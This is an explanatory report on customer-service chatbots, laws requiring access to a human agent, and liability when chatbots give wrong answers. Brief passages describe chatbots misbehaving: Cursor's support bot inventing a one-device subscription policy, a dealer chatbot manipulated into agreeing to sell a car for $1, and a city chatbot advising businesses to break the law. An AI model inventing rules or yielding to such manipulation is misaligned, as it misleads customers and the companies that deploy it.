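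In some studies, about a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI have rehired some of them or expressed regret, according to TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026). That figure covers every kind of job, and expressing regret is much easier than rehiring. The other two-thirds can't all be counted as successes either, since some may have had regrets without saying so. The figure's broad category includes cases with little bearing on chatbots, such as Ford, which said in June 2026 that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI tools for quality control fell short.

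Leggett expects companies to fully automate simple inquiries and leave the more nuanced ones to people, with AI still reducing the number of jobs overall. Klarna's record fits that forecast better than it fits a general return to human service. The same is true of T-Tech's 2026 trial, in which a new AI agent raised containment while repeat contacts fell. A company planning its staffing should expect to keep a smaller team for harder problems, but it should not cut jobs until it has evidence that the software is solving the easy ones.

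### Putting a value on an unsolved problem

A company can estimate what an unsolved problem costs it by adding up the likely consequences:

cost of an unsolved problem = (extra chance that the customer leaves × profit lost) + cost of repeat contacts + cost of complaints + cost of disputed payments

The extra chance that a customer leaves because of an unsolved problem is the share of customers with unsolved problems who leave, minus the share among similar customers whose problems were solved. Using the first share alone would overstate the cost, because some of those customers would have left anyway.

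Klarna's accounts give a realistic figure for the profit. The company expects its transaction margin (revenue minus the costs of processing payments, bad loans and funding) to be $1.62 billion to $1.65 billion in 2026. That is about $13.60 a year for each of its 120 million customers. A customer who would have stayed another three years would be worth about $41, close to the $40 loss in the earlier examples.

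If lost business were the only cost, a blocked customer would have to be 22 percentage points more likely to leave before the loss exceeded $8.89. If the customer would have stayed only one more year, the increase would have to be 65 points. Few companies would see an effect that large from one bad chat, so a company with customers like Klarna's might well conclude that blocking them is profitable.

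Including the other costs can reverse that conclusion. The probabilities below and the costs of disputes and complaints are invented. A repeat call still costs $8.

| Consequence | Chance per unsolved problem | Cost when it happens | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer leaves who would have stayed | 10% | $41 | $4.10 |
| Customer phones later and reaches staff | 30% | $8 | $2.40 |
| Customer disputes a card payment | 4% | $40 | $1.60 |
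| Customer complains to a regulator or executive | 2% | $100 | $2.00 |
| **Total** | | | **$10.10** |

At a cost of $10.10 per unsolved problem, design B loses money. If only 5% of customers leave, the cost falls to $8.05 and design B makes money. It breaks even when about 7% leave. Legal penalties and the loss of people put off by a friend's bad experience would add to the cost and lower the break-even percentage.

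Averages can mislead here too. Klarna says people who use its payment card, about 6% of its customers, shop with it three times as often as others. If each purchase earns the same margin, a card user is worth about $36 a year and everyone else about $12. The company loses far more when it blocks a card user, and a chatbot that treats everyone alike will block some of them. But people who frequently contact support may be less profitable than average, so a company should base its estimate on the value of the customers who ask for help.

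At the second-quarter rate in the same accounts, Klarna spends about $232 million a year on customer service and operations. Spending 10% more would pay for itself if each year it kept, for another three years, about 570,000 customers who would otherwise have left, which is only 0.5% of all Klarna's customers.

A company can estimate whether 5% or 10% of blocked customers leave by running the experiment described earlier, in which a random group gets a working button for reaching staff, and following both groups for a year. Opinion surveys cannot settle this. Design B leaves 162 more problems unsolved per 1,000 contacts, and if 7% of those customers leave as a result, the company loses about 11 customers per 1,000. If 15% of customers leave in a normal year, the experiment would need roughly 16,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A large bank could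 recruit that many in days, but a small company will have to rely on repeat calls, complaints and disputed payments, which show up sooner and are easier to count.

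## Meeting the legal duty to offer a person

A company that saves money by keeping customers from reaching a person has little reason to stop unless the law makes the practice expensive. California and Spain have passed laws on access to a person, New York City has proposed a rule, and the European Union requires access for some financial services. None of these measures guarantees an immediate conversation with someone who can solve the problem.

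| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who must comply | What they must offer | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 1609 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Businesses with over $500 million in annual revenue | A person or an appointment with one | 15 minutes, or one business day for an appointment |
| California's AB 578 | In force | Food delivery platforms | A person, if the automated system can't help | None fixed |
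| New York City's rule | Proposed | Companies doing business in the city | A one-step route to a queue, or an alternative such as an email address | None fixed |
| Spain's Law 10/2025 | Companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt | Large companies and providers of basic services | A person on request | Three minutes on average, for 95% of calls |
| EU Directive 2023/2673 | Applies since 19 June 2026 | Firms selling financial services to consumers online | A person before the contract, and sometimes after it | None fixed |
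| US Keep Call Centers in America Act | Not passed | Companies whose call centres serve US customers | A transfer to a US call centre on request | Not in force |

### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026. During its regular business hours, a large company must give customers a simple way to ask for a person on every platform where it provides customer service, including chatbots and phone lines. When a customer asks, the company must make a good-faith effort to do one of two things:

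- connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes
- give the customer a specific appointment within one business day

Once a person has answered, the company must try to keep each hold under 15 minutes and the total time on hold and in escalation queues under an hour. It may not present a chatbot as human. If it sells online and has a phone line, it must post the number clearly on its website.

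The customer's request is enough to trigger the duty. Business groups had asked the legislature to apply it only when the chatbot couldn't deal with the problem, but the final text has no such condition. A chatbot can still answer first, and the law doesn't stop it from suggesting more answers during the 15 minutes.

The law exempts credit reporting agencies, hospitals' communications about health care, and phone and water services that comply with the state utility regulator's own rules. Pharmacies can comply by returning a call within one business hour. Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, who wrote the bill, got the idea after he waited hours on the phone to get a prescription filled and then went to the pharmacy in person, according to an SFGate report in GovTech's *California Lawmakers Consider 15-Minute Mandate for Reaching a Live Agent*.

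Only public prosecutors can sue under AB 1609. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one.

California already had a narrower law, AB 578, which since January 2026 has required food delivery platforms to let customers contact a person if an automated system cannot address their concern. That condition lets a platform argue that its chatbot addressed a complaint about a missing meal by offering a small credit. AB 1609 avoids this argument for companies large enough to be covered.

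### How five minutes became fifteen

Zbur first proposed a much stricter law. According to his office's *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces "Right to Human Customer Service" Act* (2026), companies would have had to offer a live representative by chat or phone within five minutes. The January bill would have required this service from 8 am to 6 pm every day (BillTrack50 summary, 2026).

| Version | Time to reach a person | Limit on holds | Other terms |
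|---|---|---|---|
| 19 March | 5 minutes | 5 minutes each, 10 in total | Online platforms must offer phone service |
| 14 April | Good-faith effort at 15 minutes | 15 minutes each, an hour in total | Customers get an estimated wait and can choose an appointment instead |
| 25 June | Good-faith effort at 15 minutes, or an appointment | Unchanged | The company can choose the appointment |
| Final | Unchanged | Unchanged | The way to ask for a person need not be "clear and conspicuous", only "simple" |

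Zbur told SFGate that lobbyists had at one point asked for an hour, and that he settled on 15 minutes. Customers lost more when they could no longer choose whether to book an appointment. The April version, as described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, let a customer decide whether to wait or book a call for later, and whether to communicate by text, email or phone. The final law lets the company make both decisions.

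The legislature also dropped a power for the attorney general to write detailed regulations. That leaves courts to settle the many unclear phrases.

Some changes favoured business, but others made the law stricter. The April version applied only to companies that offered a chatbot, whereas the final law covers any company above the revenue threshold that provides goods and services to Californians. The legislature also removed an exception in the April version for cases where strict timing could increase fraud.

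### How a company could comply on paper

A company could offer every customer an appointment and never connect anyone within 15 minutes. Someone whose bank card stopped working on a Friday afternoon might then wait until Monday. A commenter on Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026) predicted that companies would schedule a call for the next day and then say the customer hadn't picked up. The law requires an appointment "at which a customer service agent will call or connect", but doesn't cover what happens after a missed call.

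The person who answers may not be able to help. When the Assembly passed the bill in May, Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur's office quoted him as saying that people deserve to reach "a real person who can help". In June, a business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce asked whether connecting a customer to any live representative would be enough, since the customer might instead need, for example, a fraud or language specialist (CalChamber, 2026).

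The final text defines an agent as someone who provides customer service or support, with no mention of authority to settle the problem. The one-hour limit on waiting discourages long chains of transfers, but it doesn't stop a company from using the two-level service desk that Dukes and Zhu described, in which first-line staff can offer only a small credit.

Other gaps come from definitions:

- **Phone lines.** A company that has no phone service on 1 January 2027 doesn't have to start one, provided customers can promptly connect with a person in another way. The June version used 1 January 2026. The later date lets a company close its phone line in December 2026 and avoid having to reopen it.
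- **Free versions.** The law doesn't apply to "services or parts of services that offer a free option". A streaming company with a free tier might argue that this excludes its paying subscribers too. The word "parts" suggests that only the free tier is exempt.
- **Opening hours.** Regular business hours are the hours when a company customarily runs customer service. The definition "includes" ten hours a day over five days or eight hours over seven, but it isn't clear whether this is a minimum.
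- **New customers.** The law covers service to prospective customers but identifies Californians by their account address, which someone without an account doesn't have.

The good-faith standard gives companies more protection than any of these gaps. A company meets it by using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed and intended to achieve compliance. A company with a sensible staffing plan could therefore miss the 15-minute limit often without breaking the law.

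CalChamber wanted to delete the words "designed and intended" because they invite disputes about a company's motives. Prosecutors may find those words the most useful in the law, because a company that told its product team to reach 90% containment, and rewarded the team for reaching it, would have a harder time showing that it designed its service to connect customers with a person when they asked.

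The penalties could be trivial or enormous, because the law doesn't define a single violation. Suppose a company ignores 1,000 requests. If a court counts them as one violation, the maximum penalty is $5,000. Design B, which hid the option to ask for a person, saved $1,440 per 1,000 contacts, so the company would recover the penalty after about 3,500 contacts. If the court counts each request separately, the maximum is

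$5,000 + (999 × $10,000) = $9,995,000

CalChamber asked the legislature to rule out penalties per customer or per call. The final law neither rules them out nor clearly authorises them.

Violations may be harder to prove than to penalize. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), a submission from a libertarian think tank, pointed out that the March version didn't require companies to log response times, so the attorney general would have had to prove repeated delays from customers' complaints. The final law doesn't require logging either, and it lacks the complaint process that the March version required, so prosecutors will depend on whatever records companies choose to keep.

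### New York City's proposed rule

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule with a different approach on 20 October 2026. Companies would break the rule if they promised customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably sent people to menus that didn't address their problem, or gave them irrelevant or wrong answers. According to Brinsa, the city would presume a violation if a company used an automated system and offered no way to reach a person. The company would have the burden of rebutting that presumption.

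New York City's proposed rule would cover phone menus as well as AI chatbots, and companies would have to tell customers at the start that they aren't dealing with a person (Ashurst Perkins Coie, *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*). Unlike California's, it has no revenue threshold. It would apply to any company doing business in the city, wherever the company is based (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*).

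To offer a route to a person, a company could provide a single step, such as pressing zero or saying "agent", that puts the customer in a queue and gives an estimated wait. If no staff are available or the queue is unreasonably long, the company could offer one of seven alternatives:

- the hours when staff are available
- a phone number
- a live chat
- a contact form
- a number for text messages
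- an email address
- a way to leave a message and request a callback, with a stated time for the reply

Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, describes a duty to connect people to a person quickly if a chatbot can't fulfil their request. The duty is weaker than this description suggests because it allows alternatives. A company that understaffed its queue could give most customers an email address instead and argue that it had complied. The city would then have to show that the email service was unreasonable.

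The proposed records are stronger than anything in California's law. At least once a year, a company would have to count two kinds of automated contact:

- contacts resolved without a transfer to a person
- contacts from customers who had already used the system in the previous 72 hours

The second count is a check on the first, because some customers who got useless answers will come back within three days.

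Companies could manipulate both counts. In the invented week of 1,000 chats described earlier, a company could report from 250 to 600 resolved contacts, depending on how it counted chats in which the customer stopped replying. The first count will mean little unless the final rule defines "resolved" and companies apply the definition consistently.

The 72-hour window can miss problems that take longer to appear. If a chatbot tells a customer that a refund will arrive in five working days, the customer won't know the refund has failed until after the window has closed. Alibaba's researchers used a seven-day window. An auditor could calculate the rate for both periods and look for a jump in customers coming back on the fourth day.

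The rule would also require logs of individual contacts. Brinsa notes that these logs would distinguish customers who reached a person from those who only joined a queue or received an alternative, but would not show whether anyone corrected the charge or returned the promised call.

Fines would start at $525, rise to $1,050 for a second violation and reach $3,500 for each one after that. Companies would also owe restitution to the customers they harmed. Restitution may be the better deterrent when a company profits from withholding refunds, because it takes away the gain. If a company has kept $40 each from 1,000 customers, it would have to repay $40,000 before paying any fine. AB 1609 itself provides only for penalties. (The New York proposal would also stop companies from using their reliance on technology as a defence.)

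The department would enforce the rule. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, describes the department's bigger budget, additional staff and new data-analysis division. The department can issue subpoenas and take companies to court. It can't challenge a practice as unconscionable until it has made a rule on the subject, but a bill introduced in the City Council on 12 November would let it act without one.

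WilmerHale still listed the chatbot rule as a proposal on 17 November, two days before the public hearing. The department's commissioner, Samuel Levine, said the start date would depend on how many comments the city received, and that companies would get a transition period.

The department published its last major consumer rule, the "click to cancel" rule on subscriptions, on 8 April 2026, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani, Commissioner Levine Announce First-In-The-Nation Municipal “Click to Cancel” Rule* (2026). The office announced the final version in July, and the rule took effect on 1 October. At the same pace, the chatbot rule would take effect in mid-April 2027, but many comments could delay it.

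### Spain, the EU and other countries

Spain's Law 10/2025 sets the shortest time limit, aiming to have 95% of calls answered in under three minutes on average. It applies to large companies, including those with at least 250 employees or more than €50 million in turnover, and to providers of basic services such as electricity and telecoms. These companies can't rely on automated replies alone, and customers can ask for a person. Consumer authorities can fine companies up to €100,000.

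A company can meet a limit on the average wait while some callers wait much longer. If half the callers get through at once and the other half wait just under six minutes, the average is under three minutes. A company could also answer quickly all morning and leave callers waiting at lunchtime, when many people are free to phone. The law's 95% requirement also exempts one call in 20, and those calls may come from the customers with the hardest problems.

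EU law gives most customers less protection. The Consumer Rights Directive requires online sellers to provide a phone number and an email address, and bars them from charging more than the basic rate for calls about an existing contract. It doesn't expressly require a person to answer, so a company might try to use a phone menu to comply.

Directive 2023/2673 adds a right to human intervention for financial services sold at a distance. If the seller uses online tools such as chatbots or automated advice, the customer can get a person's help before signing the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. National authorities enforce the right through each country's own law. It is strongest before the sale, when the company already has a reason to provide staff. A customer who disputes a charge two years later has to show that the case is "justified".

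The European Commission plans to address manipulative online design and other unfair practices in a Digital Fairness Act. Its work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text, so for now the plan gives customers no right to reach a person.

Brazil has regulated this for longer. Its Decree 11,034 of 2022 requires companies in federally regulated industries, such as banks, airlines and telecoms, to have people answering the phone for at least eight hours a day. The UK has no general right to reach a person, though the Consumer Duty described earlier prohibits financial firms from putting unreasonable barriers in customers' way.

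Two US senators introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act in 2025. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it would require human agents to disclose their location immediately and AI agents to disclose immediately that they are AI. Both would have to transfer customers to a US call centre on request. The bill mainly aims to keep jobs in the country, and would also penalise companies that move call centres abroad. The committee said federal efforts in this area had so far been unsuccessful. In August 2026, *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* asked why Washington was leaving people in chat loops while states passed laws.

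### The argument over staffing and cost

Opponents of AB 1609 objected most to how it would affect staffing for busy times. Reason Foundation wrote that fluctuating demand is one of the main reasons companies use chatbots, and that the five-minute limit would force them to employ more people. In its June letter, CalChamber warned that companies might have to staff for peak demand all the time.

An invented example shows how much the limit matters. A company has 20 staff, each of whom can take eight calls an hour, so together they can take 160. This is enough for the usual 140 requests an hour. During one busy hour, 240 customers ask for a person. By the end of it, 80 are still waiting, and the last of them will wait

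80 ÷ 160 = half an hour

To keep that wait under five minutes, the company would need 28 staff for the hour. A 15-minute limit would require 24, so Zbur's compromise cut the extra staff from eight to four. With appointments, the company would need no extra staff, because the original 20 could serve 200 of the customers within 15 minutes and call the other 40 later in the day, when demand had dropped.

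Accounting for the random timing of calls would raise these numbers somewhat, but the calculation shows why the objection is now much weaker. The final law lets a company spread a peak over a whole business day. It also excuses emergencies, power cuts and IT outages, but probably not a predictable rush such as the one before Christmas.

CalChamber's largest cost claims concerned a provision that is no longer in the law. In an April letter, CalChamber said that companies might each need dozens of call centres with hundreds or thousands of workers, because the bill then required every online platform to offer phone service. It added that some businesses might fail and others would raise prices. Neither that letter nor the June one gives a dollar estimate, so these warnings are hard to test.

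The technology for handing a conversation to a person is becoming standard, so most of the remaining cost is staff time. PYMNTS reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building this feature into their AI service products.

### Whether deadlines rush staff

The tech lobby group Internet.Works argued that the time limits would push staff to put speed ahead of solving the problem. CalChamber described a caller who claims to be a dead customer's executor and wants to transfer the customer's pension. Staff have to confirm the death and the caller's identity and legal authority, and hurrying makes fraud more likely. New staff and callers who speak another language also need more time.

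Zbur replied that someone who phones during a lunch hour should be able to finish before going back to work. This is a good argument for a limit on waiting, but it doesn't answer the point about careful checks.

The final law partly answers it by limiting only waiting time. An employee can talk to the executor for two hours without breaking any limit, and can put the call on hold for up to 15 minutes at a time to check documents. But every long conversation delays the next customer, and earlier experience with handle-time targets suggests that managers may respond by telling staff to hurry. They could instead offer appointments to the next customers.

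### Free services and useful chatbots

Internet.Works also objected that a free app would face the same rules as a paid subscription, and that companies would have to provide phone support. These objections apply more to the March version of AB 1609 than to the final version. The bill now covers only services that customers pay for, and it doesn't require a company without a phone line to open one.

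Its argument that phone support isn't always best is stronger. A customer who needs to upload an identity document may be safer using an online form than reading personal details to someone on a recorded line. AB 1609 allows for this by letting companies provide a person through chat.

Internet.Works also claimed that companies would replace helpful chatbots with static help pages to avoid the duty. That might have worked under the April version, which covered only companies with chatbots. The final law covers large companies whether or not they have a chatbot. But its duty applies to platforms "through which the large private business provides customer service", and a company might argue that a static help page isn't such a platform. If courts accepted that argument, the law could make service worse for people a chatbot would have helped.

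### The case for a mandate

Supporters see a duty to offer a person as a minimum requirement that still lets companies use chatbots. The Communications Workers of America, the union that sponsored AB 1609, wrote that people who can't reach help may lose access to health care or other basic needs. Most of the bill's supporters were labour groups, which have an interest in the law because it protects their members' jobs. The companies that opposed it have just as clear an interest in keeping staffing costs low.

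The Assembly committee cited an Ipsos survey in which 35% of respondents said chatbots solved their problems effectively and 88% preferred to talk to a person. Like the surveys discussed earlier, it measures opinions, and it predates the latest AI agents. The better argument for a mandate is that some companies can profit from keeping customers from reaching a person, while the customers bear the loss. Competition won't reliably correct this if people discover how bad the service is only after buying.

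Reason Foundation proposed a different standard, based on whether customers can get their problems resolved, either by a person or by software. This would reward a company whose AI agent works well and would remain relevant as the technology improves. It also comes closer to what customers want.

But resolution is much harder to verify than a 15-minute wait. Companies already disagree about whether a customer's silence counts as a resolution, and a standard that let them decide would reward those with the most generous definition. Reason Foundation's own complaint about missing response times applies even more strongly here, because a prosecutor would need evidence of how each problem turned out. New York's proposal combines the two approaches by requiring a route to a person and forbidding service that repeatedly fails to address the problem, though words such as "unreasonably" will be hard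 to apply.

### When the time limit becomes the target

Goodhart's law applies to a legal deadline as well as to a containment rate. A company that reports the share of customers it connects within 15 minutes can improve that figure without helping more people.

It could change the order of the queue. Suppose 10 customers have waited 20 minutes, another 20 have waited 10 minutes, and staff can take 20 calls in the next five minutes.

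| Who goes first | Customers connected within 15 minutes | What happens to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Those who have waited longest | 10 of 30 | The last 10 have waited 15 minutes and are next |
| Those still within the limit | 20 of 30 | The last 10 have waited 25 minutes, and new customers may overtake them |

The second order doubles the share connected on time by abandoning the customers who have waited longest. A company that faced the same penalty for a 16-minute wait as for a two-hour wait would have a reason to choose that order. California's one-hour limit on cumulative waits reduces this incentive only if it applies to customers who haven't yet reached anyone, and the text can be read either way.

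Appointments can make the figures look better still. Suppose 1,000 customers ask for a person, and the company connects 400 within 15 minutes and gives the other 600 an appointment for the next day. If 30% of those 600 miss the call, only 820 customers speak to anyone, but the company could still report that it met the standard every time. To measure access, an auditor should count the customers who spoke to a person by the end of the next business day.

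A company can also reduce the number of requests. Under design B, 120 of 1,000 customers reached staff and 280 gave up. If the company connected all 120 within 15 minutes, it could claim perfect compliance because the limit wouldn't apply to anyone who couldn't find the option. Making the option hard to find would then help the company meet both the time limit and its containment target. California's requirement of a simple way to ask should rule out the worst versions of this, but the legislature dropped "clear and conspicuous", which makes it harder to challenge an option that customers can use only if they know the right words.

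AB 1609 has not yet taken effect, so it is too early to know whether companies will respond in these ways. Prosecutors could find out by posing as customers, asking for a person in ordinary language at different times of day, accepting whatever appointment the company offers and recording whether anyone calls.

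## Working out who is liable when the chatbot is wrong

A company can still owe money to a customer who acted on a chatbot's wrong answer, even if it gives every customer a route to staff. A containment target makes this more likely, because a chatbot that can't pass on an unusual question has to refuse it or guess. A guess can mislead the customer and cost money, and customers who can't reach staff have no easy way to check it.

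### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), was about a few hundred Canadian dollars. Rivers decided it on behalf of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date the ticket was issued. But the reply linked to a page that said the airline didn't accept applications after the trip.

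Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. In February an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund.

Nothing in the decision suggests that Air Canada had a containment target or kept Moffatt from reaching staff. Moffatt phoned the airline on the first day and was told that each fare would be about $380. There was no evidence that the representative mentioned when to apply. Access to a person doesn't prevent this kind of loss if the customer has no reason to doubt the chatbot.

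The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements.

| What Moffatt had to prove | What the tribunal found |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed them a duty of care | It did, as a company serving a consumer |
| The statement was untrue or misleading | The chatbot contradicted the airline's own policy page |
| Air Canada was negligent | It hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
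| Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement | They had no reason to know which part of the site was right |
| Relying on it caused a loss | They wouldn't have flown at the last minute at full fare |

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The famous claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" is Rivers' paraphrase of that argument, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

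He awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, for a total of $812.02. The damages appear to be $20 too low. By the decision's figures, the flights cost $1,640.36 and would have cost $969.48 at the bereavement fare, a difference of $670.88. Two sums in the decision are off by $10 each.

### How far the decision reaches

The tribunal hears claims of up to $5,000, according to the law firm Lerners LLP, and Business Law Today points out that its ruling wasn't a court decision. Judges may find the reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it.

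The tribunal also had little evidence. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented Air Canada, and there was no oral hearing. The airline didn't describe how its chatbot worked. It relied on contract terms without submitting them, so the tribunal never decided whether those terms would have protected the airline.

The lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) sees the case as a small step beyond earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Moffatt used the chatbot 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The decision therefore gives little guidance on whether a company is negligent if it carefully tests a language model, knows the model will sometimes be wrong and uses it anyway.

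Other courts have considered false automated statements, though in disputes about reputation rather than customer service. In February 2024, a regional court in Kiel, Germany, held a business-information website responsible for wrongly reporting that a company faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets. The operator was liable even though software had produced the entry without human involvement.

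In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a case about ChatGPT falsely telling a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. OpenAI won partly because it had warned users about errors and the journalist hadn't believed the claim. An airline would find it harder to use that reasoning, because customers have good reason to believe its chatbot about its own fares.

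### Four routes to liability

The claim in Moffatt was for negligent misrepresentation. Negligence may be the hardest element to prove against a company that tests its chatbot, and the outcome could depend on internal records. If an audit had found wrong answers about refunds and the company left them in place, a customer could argue that it knew of the danger. An instruction to avoid handovers even when the chatbot is unsure would also help the customer. The risk of creating such evidence gives companies a reason not to look for errors, but failing to test is itself evidence of carelessness.

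**Contract law** can make the company liable when the chatbot makes a definite offer and the customer accepts it. Under the US E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract can be valid even though software helped form it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the company. British consumers have a more direct argument under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which makes what a trader writes about its service a term of the contract if the consumer takes it into account when deciding to buy.

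Enforcing a chatbot's promise and claiming damages for misrepresentation can lead to different sums. Suppose a chatbot quotes $30 a month for a one-year phone plan that really costs $50, and an equivalent plan elsewhere costs $45. A customer who enforces the promise gets the $20 difference from the quoted price for 12 months, or $240. Damages for misrepresentation would put the customer where they would have been without the false statement, which is on the rival plan, so they would get the $5 difference between the two plans for 12 months, or $60.

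**Unfair or deceptive practice** is usually the easiest claim for a regulator to bring. Under New York City's consumer law, a statement made in connection with a sale is deceptive if it has the capacity or tendency to mislead consumers. The city doesn't have to prove that the company was careless or that anyone lost money. Customers can sue under a separate state law and recover their actual loss or $50, whichever is greater.

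A company can be liable for breaking a sector rule even if its chatbot never said anything false. Under Regulation E, the US rules on electronic payments, a bank generally has ten business days to investigate an error a customer reports. A customer gives notice of a stolen card by taking reasonable steps to tell the bank, even if no particular employee receives the message. Telling the bank's chatbot may well be enough. If the conversation then ends without reaching an employee, the bank could be responsible for later thefts that none of its staff know about.

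### Whether the usual defences work

A disclaimer helped OpenAI in *Walters*, and Business Law Today advises companies to warn customers of a chatbot's limits. *Moffatt* doesn't settle whether such a warning would protect a company from liability, because the decision mentions no disclaimer.

A general warning is weak protection when a chatbot's purpose is to explain a company's rules, because users can't tell from it which answers to distrust. New York City's chatbot for business owners carried a notice that it might occasionally give incorrect information. Fortune (2024) reported that the chatbot misstated local policies and advised companies to break the law, and that the mayor at the time left it online while admitting that some answers were wrong.

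A better warning would tell customers to confirm an answer with staff before spending money, but it would help only if they could reach staff. A company weakens its own disclaimer if it protects its containment rate by making staff hard to reach.

Air Canada pointed out that the correct information was elsewhere on its site. Rivers rejected this because the airline couldn't explain why customers should trust one page more than another, or why they should have to check. The link in the chatbot's message didn't change the outcome. A company would have a stronger case if the chatbot displayed the rule itself beside the answer, because a customer who could see the contradiction would find it harder to show that they had reasonably relied on the answer.

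**Obvious error** is the strongest of the three defences, but it covers the fewest cases. In 2003 a Singapore website mistakenly offered printers worth S$3,854 for S$66, and six buyers ordered 1,606 of them. The Court of Appeal held the contracts void because the buyers knew about the mistake. A California car dealer would probably have had the same defence in 2023, when a user manipulated its chatbot into agreeing to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. But customers can't easily recognise most errors about policy, because a wrong answer such as a 90-day window for claiming a discount sounds normal.

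### The policy that Cursor's chatbot invented

In April 2025 Cursor, an AI code editor, was logging users out when they switched computers. One of them emailed support and got a reply from "Sam", an AI system, which said that a subscription covered only one device as a security measure. There was no such policy. Users said on Reddit and Hacker News that they were cancelling.

Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, apologised publicly and blamed an incorrect response from an AI support bot. The company refunded the user who had reported the problem and said it would label AI replies to support emails.

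The legal exposure was probably small, because the false policy took something away from users instead of promising them anything, and a user who cancelled a monthly subscription lost little. A company that enforced an invented restriction would face more legal risk, because it would be denying customers something they had paid for. Ashurst Perkins Coie explains that New York City's proposed rule would also treat the missing label as a deceptive practice in itself.

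### New York City's suit and its no-technology-defence rule

New York City has sued CarGurus, a website for comparing cars, alleging that it misled customers about vehicle prices (Kalmowitz, 2026, *CarGurus Sued By New York City For Allegedly Lying About Dealership Prices*). The city also alleges junk fees, false advertising and a misleading AI chatbot. *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (Newsroom America, 2026), which reproduces the city's text, presents these allegations as facts.

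CarGurus had already changed how it treats fees. From 14 July it stopped giving deal ratings to used cars without disclosed fees and moved them lower in search results, according to Auto Remarketing's *CarGurus joins list of dealer service providers responding to FTC demands*. That may help it on the fees, but it doesn't address the chatbot allegation. A judgment on that allegation would carry more weight than *Moffatt* because it would come from a court.

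The city also wants to rule out the argument that a company isn't responsible for what its software did. In September three city agencies declared that a business can't escape responsibility for a deceptive statement "because it was generated by a chatbot". Brinsa notes that the declaration announced no new legal standard. The customer-service rule that the city proposed in October would make the principle a regulation. Using or relying on a technology would be no defence to any violation that the consumer department polices. The public can comment until 18 December.

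California already has a similar law. Since January 2026, defendants there who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the system caused the harm, or whether anyone could have foreseen it. New York's provision wouldn't make every wrong answer illegal either. The proposed customer-service rule covers only repeated and unreasonable errors, so one wrong answer to one customer wouldn't break it. Hundreds of customers who got the same wrong answer would have a much stronger case.

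Executives may also be personally liable, since WilmerHale warns that the department has been willing to pursue individuals as well as companies. The POWER Act, announced in the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani to Introduce POWER Act Allowing New Yorkers to Sue* (2026), would let customers themselves sue over unfair business practices, but it was still pending in mid-November.

### How the company and its vendor divide the loss

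A misled customer will usually claim against the company whose name is on the chatbot. Whether that company can recover the money from its software vendor depends on their contract, and three kinds of clause matter most:

- **Warranty.** Vendors commonly promise that the software will run as described, but not that each answer will be accurate.
- **Indemnity.** This is a promise to cover the other party's losses from certain claims. Vendors often offer one for copyright or patent claims, which wouldn't cover a customer who got wrong advice about a refund.
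- **Liability cap.** Many contracts limit what the vendor owes to the fees the client paid over the previous 12 months.

A client with bargaining power can ask for an indemnity that covers policies the chatbot invents. The vendor will reasonably want to exclude errors that came from the client's outdated help pages, so the contract should require logs that show which documents the chatbot used. The contract should also settle who is responsible when the client has restricted handovers to staff. A vendor could fairly object to paying for a wrong guess at a question that its software would otherwise have passed to a person.

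Insurance may not cover a company when its chatbot is wrong. General liability policies typically cover injury and property damage, not a customer's lost refund. Errors-and-omissions insurance is better suited to such claims, but some insurers have begun to exclude AI from it. W. R. Berkley drafted one such exclusion in 2025. That year, the start-up Armilla launched specialised cover through Lloyd's of London. It pays when an AI system performs worse than it did at the outset, so it wouldn't cover a single mistake by a chatbot that was performing as expected.

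### Weighing the savings against the payouts

Design B, which hid the option to ask for a person, contained 180 more contacts per 1,000 than design A, or 18,000 more a year for a company with 100,000 annual contacts. Suppose 5% of those customers, or 900, act on a wrong answer that staff would have got right, and each loses $650, about as much as Moffatt did. Suppose also that only 2% of the 900 pursue a claim, since Moffatt had to persist for 15 months, and that each claim costs the company $1,000, including fees and staff time.

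| Item | Sum | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Staff costs saved | 18,000 × $8 | +$144,000 |
| Extra vendor fees | 18,000 × $0.99 | −$17,820 |
| Individual claims | 18 × $1,000 | −$18,000 |
| **Result without a regulator** | | **+$108,180** |
| Restitution to everyone else | 882 × $650 | −$573,300 |
| **Result with restitution** | | **−$465,120** |

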